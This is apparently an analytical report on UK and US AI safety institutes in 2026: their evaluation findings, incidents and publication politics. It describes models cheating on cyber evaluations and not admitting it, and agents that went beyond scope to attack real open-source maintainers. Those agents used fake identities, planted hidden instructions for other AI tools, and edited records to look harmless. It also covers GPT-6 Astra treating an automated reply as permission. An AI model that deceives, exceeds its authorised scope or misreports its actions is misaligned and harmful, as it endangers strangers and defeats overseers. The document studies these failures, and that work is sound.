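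UK AISI also asked the models afterwards whether they had done anything suspicious or prohibited. They did not consistently acknowledge the cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Constantin took this to mean that most would not admit wrongdoing. The institute was more cautious, noting that models often acknowledged an action but described it as allowed, perhaps because they had misunderstood the rules. The models' written reasoning was not much more useful. It often did not mention the cheating, and in some cases a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead.

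One episode in the post involves a model that UK AISI did not name. Staff had accidentally misconfigured a test, making it impossible to solve. The model kept trying, and eventually wrote and ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach the institute's evaluation systems. This set off a security alert but did no damage. UK AISI did not say why it left out the name. It may have thought it unfair to name a model for its behaviour in a broken test, although two weeks later it named two models in an incident that was also partly the institute's fault.

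The report came 89 days after OpenAI released GPT-5.5 and 105 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, too late to inform decisions about adopting them at launch. UK AISI did not mention showing its findings to either company. It quoted the raw reasoning of GPT-5.6 Sol and Mythos Preview. OpenAI had withheld o1's raw reasoning from outside testers, so the institute presumably had some permission to publish these quotations. Neither company appears to have replied publicly.

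The post's subtitle reported cheating in "all of our capability evaluations", while the summary in UK AISI's list of posts has "all of our cyber capability evaluations". The narrower version is correct because the post covers only cyber tests. The institute seems to have added "cyber" after publication. The change is small and does not favour any developer.

### UK AISI's own incident

Four days after the cheating report, agents in another UK AISI cyber test began acting against real people and organisations on the internet. They continued until 28 July, when the institute's security staff noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. UK AISI published its *Incident Report* a week later, on 4 August.

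The test compared an existing practice network with a new one, using seven models in 122 runs. In 10 of those runs, UK AISI found 19 actions that went beyond the limits of the test:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5 looks much worse than GPT-5.6 Sol here, and probably was, but its nine runs were not independent. Most of the actions were part of one sustained line of activity. An agent also left public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. The other five models averaged fewer than nine runs each, too few to rule out similar behaviour in any of them.

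The most serious case was an attempted supply-chain attack, in which an attacker plants malicious code in software that other people will install. According to Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control*, a Mythos 5 agent mistook a real open-source project for part of the test. It researched the project's maintainers, submitted a harmful change and created fake identities to press a maintainer into approving it. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity. The maintainer rejected the change.

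Agents also sent strangers messages and files, some carrying harmful code, and planted hidden instructions where other people's AI coding tools might follow them. UK AISI found no resulting harm, but acknowledged that several cases came close and that preventing harm depended on alert people.

### How UK AISI divided the responsibility

UK AISI reported the models' conduct and also blamed itself for several failures. It had given the agents open internet access so that they could download tools, a risk it had judged acceptable for earlier models and had not reconsidered "quickly enough as capabilities advanced". It had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. In a number of runs, it had also misconfigured the prompt, so the agent wrongly believed it could not solve the task without exceeding the intended scope.

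It had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that block dangerous cyber activity, but it treated this as normal practice.

UK AISI wrote that the agent had pursued its goal persistently and that nobody had told it to deceive anyone. In some runs it behaved this way even though it had the instructions it needed to solve the task as intended, so the faulty prompt can't be the whole explanation.

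The reports hardly mention the developers among the causes of this behaviour. UK AISI came closest to criticising them when it explained why it had not told the agents to avoid tricking people. It wrote that such an instruction had not clearly been necessary for "models with alignment training", the training meant to make a model act as its developer intends. This implies that the training had not worked as well as the testers expected, but UK AISI does not say so directly.

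Some of the wording favours the institute. It described the behaviour as "precisely the kind" it exists to uncover and the setting as "a controlled evaluation", although the agents were contacting strangers on the real internet and the institute did not notice for up to three days. It measured the "roughly one hour" it took to contain the incident from the discovery, not from the first unsanctioned action.

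Obsolete called the accompanying 35-page technical report "admirably thorough", but thought it reasonable to ask why UK AISI had run such a test without better controls. Four days before the incident began, OpenAI had disclosed that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face during a test. UK AISI also had a warning from its own cheating report, in which a model had run code on an outside service, though that model targeted the institute's systems rather than members of the public.

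Press coverage emphasised different parts of the account. CBS News' *AI models are behaving unexpectedly* opened with popular models taking action on their own, while Obsolete's headline was about a government institute losing control. Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* noted that UK AISI had connected models to the internet on purpose, whereas in other cases that summer a contractor had connected some of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models by mistake.

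### What the companies said, and the October investigation

UK AISI notified GitHub, where the agents had tried to plant the code, before publishing. It wrote that it would continue to work closely with Anthropic and OpenAI on the investigation, so both companies presumably knew of the incident beforehand. It did not say whether they had read a draft. UK AISI planned an independent review by METR, and the two were still discussing the review's scope. The incident report came about two months after Anthropic published the system card for Mythos 5.

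Both companies replied that the tests were unlike ordinary use. According to the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber's *Yapay zekanın aldatma yetenekleri güvenlik testlerinde yeni bir seviyeye ulaştı*, Anthropic pointed out that UK AISI had disabled the usual safeguards, and announced an internal review. OpenAI promised to keep working with others in the industry on better testing standards. As reported, neither company disputed the findings.

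UK AISI had already made the companies' main point when it wrote that the test conditions did not reflect how developers offer these models to the public, and that there was no clear sign of similar activity outside testing. The point about test conditions is true for most users, but Transformer added that some customers have access to models without the cyber safeguards, and for them the test was closer to real conditions than UK AISI or the companies suggested.

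On 23 October, 80 days after the incident report, UK AISI (2026) published a second account, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. It focused on why the model had behaved as it did. The institute had covered its security repairs in a separate post on 1 October.

The main open question from August was whether Mythos 5 had known that its targets were real. UK AISI described the evidence as mixed at the time. Obsolete quotes the agent first ruling out real-world harm, then going back and forth about whether it was in a simulation, and later concluding, "This is happening on real GitHub, so the consequences are genuine," before it carried on with the attack.

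In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) ran simulated versions of the original test and asked the model about the test's scope. As in the real incident, Mythos 5 often concluded, for invalid reasons, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people.

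The second finding weakens the best excuse for the model, that it had made an honest mistake about where it was, but does not remove it. The replications were simulations, so a model that suspected this was right, even if its stated reasons were bad. Järviniemi and colleagues concluded that evaluators should still treat such behaviour as important evidence. That seems sensible, since a model that can convince itself that real people are simulated is dangerous whether or not the belief is sincere.

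UK AISI had an interest in shifting attention from its test design to the model. But it wrote in October that a test environment must prevent harm even if the model behaves unexpectedly, which keeps the institute responsible for its test design.

The wording about Anthropic is more critical than in August. Järviniemi and colleagues found "similar results in other models across providers", much as the 2024 joint report on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet had described that model's vulnerability as common to other systems. But this time the researchers also wrote that the problems were "particularly prominent" in Anthropic's Mythos 5.

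UK AISI noted that Anthropic had done its own alignment analysis. Anthropic's assessment covered the incidents in its own testing but not the British case. The company wrote that it planned to assess those transcripts too.

### GPT-6 Astra, September 2026

UK AISI used that summer's incidents to design a test for OpenAI's next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra. Before its public release, staff gave Astra cyber tasks like the ones that had gone wrong, to see whether it would attack targets outside the permitted scope. They also switched off Astra's cyber classifiers. According to UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), the test ran entirely in a simulation generated by other language models, so no action reached a real person or system.

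GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The rates for Astra and Sol would match 14 and 3 attacks in 48 runs each. If each had 48 runs, the gap between them is probably not due to chance, but Astra's true rate could be anywhere from about 18% to 43%.

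The details resemble the July incident. Astra created fake identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to post comments disputing accurate security reviews. UK AISI then rewrote the instructions to limit the scope to the listed local systems, but Astra still occasionally completed an attack on the simulated internet.

Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which the older GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 never did. It received an automated reply to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated this as approval even when it had reasoned that the reply was probably automated. Asking is better than not asking, but when a model takes a stock reply as consent, the question becomes an excuse to attack, and a developer could easily mistake the habit for caution.

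### The effect of switching off the classifiers

The 29.2% figure is for the model without its classifiers, which are part of the product OpenAI sells. If the classifiers stopped nine in ten attacks, about 3% of runs would still end in a completed attack, and if they stopped half, about 15% would. UK AISI's results don't show how many they would stop. UK AISI noted that OpenAI's standard safeguards are designed to block this behaviour, and that isolating and monitoring the model might also be necessary.

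If an ordinary customer gave Astra the same task, the filters might block the hacking before an out-of-scope attack could arise. The result matters more to customers permitted to use less restricted versions, and to OpenAI's own staff, who work with models before all the protections are in place. Cyber filters would also do little to stop a model from exceeding its instructions in other kinds of work, such as handling a company's accounts. UK AISI did not test for that here.

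The absence of filters has less effect on comparisons between models, provided that UK AISI tested the older ones under the same conditions. The rates then show what each model attempts when the filters don't stop it, and Astra attempted more. This result is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement at the release that its alignment evaluations showed Astra to be "less likely than GPT‑5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall".

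OpenAI's statement was about how the model behaves, not what the filters catch, so switching off the classifiers does not resolve the disagreement. The word "overall" might resolve it, because a model could break fewer rules across many situations and still break more in this one. UK AISI also drew its scenarios from known incidents, which helps to find recurring faults but is a poor way to estimate how often a model misbehaves in general.

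The institute called simulation awareness the main limitation of its evidence, because Astra may have acted differently after noticing signs that it was in a simulation. It concluded only that it was "possible" the model would attempt the same thing outside one.

UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release on 3 September but did not publish its report until 28 September. The main finding was probably public much sooner. On 4 September, the security company Socket published Gooding's article *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, which referred to independent tests. OpenAI had therefore presumably included UK AISI's early results in its release documents, as it had for GPT-5.5, and if so, it saw them before the public did. There is no record of whether OpenAI commented on the later report, and Help Net Security quotes no reply from the company.

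OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 9 September, 19 days before UK AISI published. According to the card's change log, OpenAI expanded the alignment section to warn that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings" and clarified which of its tests it had built after training the model. These changes made the card more cautious, but nothing in the log connects them with the institute, and outside critics could equally have prompted them.

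### The monitoring post of December 2026

UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published on 2 December 2026, reported that several of the properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. It named some of the models, including GPT-6 Astra, which had been released 90 days earlier, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, which UK AISI had tested in a pre-release version. Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1 from early testing in September, so UK AISI had evidently regained some early access by December.

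UK AISI referred to the newest model in the post only by the codename DERWENT and did not disclose its owner, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). The most likely reason is that the developer had not yet released or announced the model.

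## Government limits on publication and access in 2026

In 2026, governments did more than developers to limit what the institutes could test and publish. In June, officials in Washington reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments. In September, the White House asked American companies to withhold new models from UK AISI. Many of the first-hand accounts come from unnamed officials, so a claim's reliability depends on who else confirmed it.

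### The executive order and the reported halt

President Trump signed an order on advanced AI and security on 2 June 2026. It directed the Treasury Secretary and the heads of the NSA and CISA, the two main federal cyber agencies, to "develop and maintain a classified benchmarking process" for the cyber abilities of advanced models, according to a letter Senator Ted Budd (2026) wrote later that month. Budd writes that these officials also decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model", and that the NSA director decides when to share assessments with developers and researchers. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* reports that companies could volunteer a model up to 30 days before its wider release. An earlier draft had reportedly proposed 90 days.

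The order may therefore limit the early access that developers usually have to government findings. In 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI saw government findings weeks before the public did. Under the new process, a company could submit a model and need the NSA director's permission to learn how it scored.

There is a reasonable case for classifying such tests. A good test of whether a model can attack real systems may contain real vulnerabilities, and a developer that has seen the tasks can train its model on them. But these reasons apply more to the tasks than to the scores. CAISI had published scores from private benchmarks for months without releasing the questions.

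On 9 June, a week after the signing, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to stop publishing model assessments while the administration put the order into effect (text available in Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*). CAISI was still testing models internally. The newspaper cited "people familiar with the matter". A White House spokeswoman, Liz Huston, neither confirmed nor denied the instruction, and called the president's AI agenda "a whole-of-government effort".

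The Journal's sources described a struggle over who would control testing. Some officials thought Cairncross and his allies wanted more control over it and complained that the order assigned a new group work that CAISI was already doing. A national security memo from the same week covered AI threats but did not mention CAISI.

White House officials had also told CAISI to take down its May announcement of agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The Journal linked the removal to the period when officials were completing the order. No source reports that the removal cancelled the agreements, but it suggests that the White House was controlling what CAISI published about its partners as well as its test results.

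Senator Ted Budd's office released his letter on 30 June, four days after its date, in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026). The letter is weak evidence that the halt happened, because Budd's only source for the halt was the Journal. He asked the administration to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible", and based his argument mainly on competition with China. Both CAISI reports he cited were about DeepSeek. He did not ask for reports on the weaknesses of American products, although his general case for open research would apply to them.

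### How CAISI could publish in July

CAISI published its assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 on 17 July, 38 days after the Journal's report. Six days later, CAISI and UK AISI published a joint assessment of Kimi K3. These publications suggest that the halt either did not cover everything or was no longer in force.

Officials most likely exempted Chinese models or approved these reports one at a time. Trump's AI Action Plan had directed CAISI to publish on Chinese models, and the results favoured American companies. The GLM-5.2 assessment was published nine days after it was completed, which would have allowed time for clearance, though ordinary editing can take as long.

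The administration may also have lifted the halt after Budd's letter. But according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, members of Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped. (Budd had asked in June, so the news agency either overlooked him or meant a later inquiry.) By November, it was reporting without qualification that the institute "has stopped publishing its research". If officials lifted the halt in July, they must have reimposed it soon afterwards, or the institute must have stopped for some other reason. An exemption followed by no further publication would have required fewer changes of mind, but no public document settles the question.

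The Journal's sources could also have exaggerated a request for caution into a ban. The later silence makes this less likely, but nobody has published the wording of the instruction.

If officials did exempt Chinese models, the halt initially removed very little from public view. Since taking that name in June 2025, CAISI had published named reports only on Chinese models, and had left companies to report its findings on American models in their own documents. The halt would then have mostly affected reports that CAISI might have written later.

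### What happened to the "more than 40" evaluations

The often-repeated figure of more than 40 evaluations comes from NIST's May announcement, which the White House reportedly ordered CAISI to remove. NIST wrote that CAISI had completed the evaluations, but not that it had published them. It did not explain whether an "evaluation" meant all the work on one model or a single exercise, or whether the total included work from before CAISI was renamed in 2025.

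By then, the American body had published about seven accounts of its tests on particular models: the two joint reports of 2024, the exercise on Llama 3.1, the post on hijacking the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and three reports on DeepSeek and Kimi models. If each account counts as one evaluation, more than 30 evaluations had no report of their own, although developers described some of that work in system cards and blog posts.

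The reported June instruction to halt publication can't have caused this gap, because the figure is from 5 May. CAISI was already keeping most of its work private when it was free to publish, perhaps because of promises to developers or because many of the tests were small or concerned unreleased models.

### OpenAI's defence of CAISI

The evidence suggests that the companies did not ask the White House to silence CAISI. In the week before the Journal's report, OpenAI published a policy blueprint that called for giving CAISI more resources and responsibilities. Its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, told reporters that the unit could do sophisticated testing and had relationships with the leading companies. According to the Journal's sources, OpenAI and other companies had also talked to administration officials about preserving CAISI's power.

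OpenAI had good commercial reasons for this. CAISI is a familiar partner that tests models by agreement and has never blocked a release. Analysts told the Journal that companies might have to change their release plans if security officials could judge a model risky and delay it. David Sacks, a venture capitalist advising the White House, worried that overzealous testing by any agency could hinder innovation.

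A company can want a strong CAISI without wanting it to publish. None of OpenAI's reported arguments was about publication, and the company already controlled most of what the public learned about CAISI's work on its models, so it could have lost an ally in the government without losing anything it wanted published. Still, no source shows a developer asking for the halt, and CAISI's named supporters included the company with perhaps the most to fear from an outspoken tester.

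### CAISSI in November

By the autumn, the American institute had been renamed CAISSI and was less independent. On 8 November the Associated Press reported that officials there had recently been asked "to informally report to an office of the White House". Its sources were two former government officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. This fits the October report that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House, though both reports may come from the same circle of people. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about CAISSI.

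The institute also had no permanent head. In April, the White House asked a new director, a former Anthropic researcher, to resign days after he started, and some officials linked this to the administration's feud with Anthropic. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since. CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's budget.

Trump had meanwhile created the Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies. On 4 October he put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of it and had it report to Trump and his chief of staff (Hindustan Times, *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*). Published accounts do not place CAISSI inside the force, but the civilian testing agency now has to work alongside it.

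Critics quoted by the Associated Press feared that the White House might alter or mute CAISSI's findings to please the industry. There is evidence that findings have been muted, at least since July, but none that they have been altered. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, argued that treating model safety as a national security matter encourages secrecy and pushes consumer protection, privacy and civil rights aside. His concern fits the June order better than theirs, because the order made classification part of the testing process.

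Others told the news agency that being closer to the president could bring the institute more attention and money, which is plausible for an organisation of its size. The public would benefit from this only if the institute could publish again, and an informal reporting line makes it harder to see who is preventing it from publishing. Congress could at least read a formal rule.

The administration has also kept the rules of its voluntary testing framework private. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, the Office of the National Cyber Director, which Cairncross heads, declined to give key documents to the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project. The nonprofit had sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government in September. Outsiders therefore can't check what rules the framework sets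 for publishing results or what companies receive for taking part.

### The British access dispute

UK AISI was still publishing, but it needed access to American models, and by September the White House wanted a say in when it got that access. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September without giving the institute early access. ITPro reported that this was the first time Anthropic had left it out of pre-release testing. British officials told the Financial Times that they feared a "wider protectionist shift" among American companies.

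Later that month, Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. Politico cited a senior US official and a person familiar with the matter. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that a British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg, so the evidence is firmer than for the June halt.

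Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* quotes the American official's reason for the request: "Because they're American companies". The official added that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. UK AISI's early access to GPT-6 Astra fits that policy only if the American review came first. The stated purpose was to secure American systems before partners received the models, which is sensible when models can find weaknesses in software. But that purpose does not obviously require keeping a model from an allied government's testers, who were looking for the same dangers.

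Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. The other accounts identify only one such model, Mythos 5.1. Access by model looks like this:

| Model | Early access for UK AISI | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, by June | Yes | A minister in the House of Lords |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, 1 September | No | UK AISI's director, in a letter to a parliamentary committee |
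| GPT-6 Astra, 3 September | Yes | The same letter, and UK AISI's own report |
| Gemini 4 Argon, from Google | Tests under way by 12 October | The AI minister, in a speech |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Yes, to a pre-release version | UK AISI's post of 2 December |

The June entry is from a Lords debate on 16 June, transcribed in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence: National Security Implications* (2026). The United States also temporarily restricted exports of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 that month, which shut out almost all foreign users. UK AISI was running Mythos 5 in late July, so by then the restrictions had either ended or did not apply to the institute.

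The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* quotes a September letter in which the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote of Mythos 5.1 that Anthropic had made clear that "no organisations outside of the US had access to the model". He added that the institute was in daily contact with Anthropic and other companies. The letter contains no complaint and does not mention the White House. The Politico report had not yet come out, so de Zoete may not have known of the request, or may have preferred not to discuss it.

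The evidence is against the theory that Anthropic excluded UK AISI from Mythos 5.1 to punish it. Four weeks before the launch, the institute had reported that Mythos 5 agents had attacked real people's software projects, and ITPro mentioned both events without claiming a link. Anthropic excluded every organisation outside the United States, and according to enikos.gr's *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*, a Greek account of the Politico story, its launch post promised to work with the US government to widen access. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had also misbehaved in the British incident, yet OpenAI gave the institute GPT-6 Astra soon afterwards.

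It is less certain that Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 because of the White House request. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* states this as fact, while Mint wrote only that Anthropic "appears to have followed" the request. Anthropic declined to comment on Politico's report. Nobody has published the date of the request, so it could have come before or after the launch.

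### The reversal in October

On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its request. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately comment, according to the Reuters account in the Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). LBC attributed the reversal to lobbying by the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan.

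Narayan largely confirmed the outcome in a speech the next day. He said that after weeks of talks with the US government and the companies "to retain access", the institute's scientists were "now conducting rigorous evaluations of the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon". This is the best evidence in the dispute because a minister said it on the record. But the only model he named was Google's, and the reported request had concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. UK AISI did not show until December that it had tested a new Anthropic model before release.

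Nine months after refusing to give a "running commentary" on the institute's tests, Narayan announced a test while it was under way. The sensitivities he had cited in January presumably still existed, but after a month of headlines about lost access, the government had a reason to show that it had some access.

He acknowledged that this access might not last. The Indian Express quotes him as saying that when "you're reliant on someone else's technology", you must be clear-eyed about "the permanence of any outcome". The newspaper also pointed out that ministers had never confirmed a wider loss of access, although the British government was now announcing its return.

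### The prime minister's letter

The British government's most visible influence on UK AISI's publications in late 2026 was to speed one up. The institute wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, on 29 November about the growing risks of AI. He quoted the letter to a parliamentary committee the next day and asked the institute to publish it that afternoon, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. His office put the four-page letter online (AI Security Institute, 2026).

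The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes UK AISI's view that current safety techniques have "significant limitations", and that there is "no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems". The institute also believed, though it remained "highly uncertain", that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them. This language is stronger than in most of its reports on single models, and the quoted passages name no company.

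The institute's warning supported Burnham's call for an international agreement on AI safety during Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. That does not make the warning wrong, and publishing it was better than keeping it private. But the prime minister chose the day the letter was published, and he could presumably have withheld one that was less useful to him.

The institute's views can also reach the public through Parliament, but this did not always happen quickly. On 7 September the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee (2026) wrote to de Zoete that the meeting it had requested in July was still unconfirmed almost two months later.

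### How dependence on access could affect what UK AISI prints

The simplest effect of losing access is that the institute has nothing to report. The loss mattered more for Mythos 5.1 than it would have for an ordinary chatbot because Anthropic did not sell the model to the public. UK AISI therefore could not test it as a customer after launch, as it could with the five models in its first results.

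Delay could do similar damage. If companies give the US government a model 30 days before release and UK AISI has to wait for the American review to end, its testers might get only the last few days. They had a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was enough only for a short summary. With less time, they might miss the system card, and customers would not see their findings until after the launch.

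Dependence could also lead the institute to soften its wording or drop a finding to avoid trouble with the companies or the White House. What it published during the dispute doesn't look softened. It published its report on GPT-6 Astra on 28 September, after the Politico story and before the reversal, with the model's unsanctioned attacks in the title. On 23 October, less than two weeks after Narayan announced the restored access, it wrote that the problems it was studying were "particularly prominent" in Mythos 5. It could easily have left out that phrase to keep Anthropic or the White House happy.

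Readers can't tell from these examples whether the institute left anything out, because they see only what it chose to publish. METR has admitted that wanting good relationships with companies influenced its judgments. UK AISI now has to keep the goodwill of a foreign government as well as that of companies.

The White House might ask the British to withhold or delay details of a model's hacking ability even when the developer was content to see them published. Developers mostly want to protect their reputation and trade secrets, whereas the White House said it wanted time to secure American systems. Neither government has published the terms of the October arrangement, so outsiders can't tell whether it included such a condition.

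## Whether any institute has publicly contradicted a domestic partner

No institute appears to have publicly contradicted a domestic partner in the strict sense. Two American publications, from November 2024 and January 2025, count as contradictions in a looser sense. The British institute has published harsher findings than either, but about American companies.

### What counts as a contradiction

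In the strict sense, an institute contradicts a domestic partner, a developer from its own country, when it publishes a finding incompatible with a specific safety claim the developer has made in public. The claim and the finding must concern the same version of the model under comparable conditions.

Each condition rules out something that could be mistaken for a contradiction. If a finding appears publicly only in the developer's system card, the institute has not challenged the developer, which disclosed the finding itself. A vague claim, such as a promise to take safety seriously, can't be false. If the company changed the model after the test, the finding and the company's claim may both be right. A test with the filters off can't refute a claim about a product sold with them on.

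The definition is demanding, but CAISI, the American institute, nearly met it when it disputed DeepSeek's own figures for V4 Pro. The case falls short only because DeepSeek is Chinese and its claim was about capability, not safety. It still shows that CAISI can contradict a company in print when it chooses to.

In the looser sense, an institute contradicts a domestic partner when it names the partner's model in its own publication and reports something unfavourable that the partner had not stressed, even if the finding does not conflict with anything the partner said.

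### Which companies are domestic

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI are all domestic companies for the American institute. Britain has no clear equivalent, since London-based Google DeepMind belongs to an American company.

Even if Google DeepMind counts as British, UK AISI does not appear to have published a named adverse report on a Gemini model. Some titles in its list of blog posts up to 26 October 2026 name models from Anthropic, OpenAI and the Chinese company Moonshot AI, but none names Gemini. Some posts compare several models and may include Gemini scores, and the anonymous results in the *Frontier AI Trends Report* may well cover Gemini too. Neither would be a report on Gemini like the April 2026 posts on Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

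UK AISI has had the opportunity to publicly contradict Google DeepMind, since it has tested Gemini models before and after Gemini 3, and the models seem open to criticism. In a large public competition on agent hijacking, 8.5% of attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded, the highest rate of any model, compared with 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5.

Nationality matters because a government may want its own companies to succeed, though it is an imperfect measure of that interest. UK AISI needs access to American companies' models, which gives it a reason not to criticise them. But unlike CAISI, it has no duty to defend American technology. A critical British report on OpenAI is therefore evidence of independence, but weaker evidence than a critical American report would be.

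### Anthropic and the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet

In October 2024, Anthropic judged that the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet "does not require ASL-3 safeguards at this ...". ASL stands for AI Safety Level, the scale in Anthropic's safety policy, and level 3 requires stricter protections for models with more dangerous abilities. Anthropic also said that the US and UK institutes had tested the model, but it did not say that they agreed with the rating.

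Campus Technology's *Anthropic Releases Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Haiku* reported that Anthropic had worked with the institutes to ensure that the model met its ASL-2 standard. The institutes' joint report contained no assessment of whether the model met that standard, so it conflicts with the article but not with anything Anthropic wrote.

The joint report's safeguard results do not contradict the ASL rating. Anthropic claimed that the model could not do enough harm to need stronger protection. That could be true even if an attack succeeded 97.8% of the time, because a model can be easy to jailbreak and still be too weak to help much with a weapon. To contradict the claim, an institute would have had to demonstrate a dangerous ability, most likely in biology. US AISI had tested only practical research skills in that area, and UK AISI withheld its results.

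Anthropic's account of the model's hacking ability was slightly more worrying than the institutes'. Anthropic reported improvement on some kinds of capture-the-flag challenge, whereas neither institute found clear evidence of an overall gain. Anthropic also reported that the upgraded model correctly refused 89.2% of the toxic requests in one public dataset, down from 96.4% for its predecessor, though it wrongly refused about half as many harmless requests from the same dataset as its predecessor had.

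A second claim by Anthropic is a better candidate for a public contradiction. Anthropic wrote that the model was "better able to recognize adversarial prompts from a user" and had trained it on such attacks. The January 2025 hijacking post on NIST's website seems to count against this claim, because new attacks designed for the model succeeded far more often than old ones.

This is still not a contradiction. Anthropic claimed an improvement over the older model, and US AISI confirmed that improvement for known attacks. Nobody knows how the older model would have done against attacks designed for it. Anthropic was also describing attacks by a malicious user, whereas in a hijacking the user is the victim.

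The hijacking post is the best example of a contradiction in the looser sense. It comes from the developer's own government, names the model and gives a figure that Anthropic had not published. The American half of the joint report is another example, because Anthropic had announced the testing but not the results.

### OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5.5

CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent would have made a strong case had CAISI published it, but only OpenAI did.

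The finding also contradicts little in OpenAI's post. OpenAI claimed that its work with the institutes had produced "stronger safeguards for widely used AI products", which describes the product after the repair. If anything, a flaw that OpenAI had already fixed supports that claim. The finding would more clearly contradict a promise at launch that the agent could resist hijacking.

UK AISI itself published its six-hour jailbreak of GPT-5.5. That weakness alone doesn't refute OpenAI's claim of "our strongest set of safeguards to date", because the claim compares GPT-5.5 with earlier models.

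OpenAI also changed the safeguards after the test. According to Digital Watch, UK AISI stressed that its capability tests do not necessarily reflect what the public can use.

As with ChatGPT Agent, the findings of CAISI, the domestic institute, appeared only in OpenAI's account.

### GPT-6 Astra and the limits of its authority

UK AISI came closest to contradicting a company over GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, called the model "our most aligned model", meaning the one that best does what its users intend. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) added that Astra was "stronger at respecting safety and security boundaries and staying within its authorized scope" than GPT-5.6 Sol.

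OpenAI supported this with a test it built after its agents broke into Hugging Face. The model receives a very hard hacking task with one authorised target. A separate internal service has a flaw that would let the model steal the answer, but the model has no permission to attack that service. With production safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target in 48% of cases, and Astra never did.

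UK AISI's simulations of supply-chain attacks ranked the two models the other way round. OpenAI can't easily dismiss this result by pointing out that production safeguards were off, because they were also off in its own test of Astra. It made that kind of reply about the incident in July, when it wrote that the test set-ups "did not reflect ordinary deployment" (OpenAI).

OpenAI's 0% result comes from one test, so a different test can't contradict it. The broader claim about authorised scope is easier to challenge, but two good arguments support it.

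OpenAI's Astra system card includes UK AISI's own count of how often the model misbehaved, which was 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access and 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. The drop from 12% to 0.4% suggests that Astra mostly obeys clearly stated limits. (UK AISI's later report gives 29.2% rather than 12%, probably because the two figures count different sets of runs.) Human testers would call the shorter instructions an oversight, though, and would expect a careful employee to know, without being told, that planting malicious code in a stranger's project was off limits.

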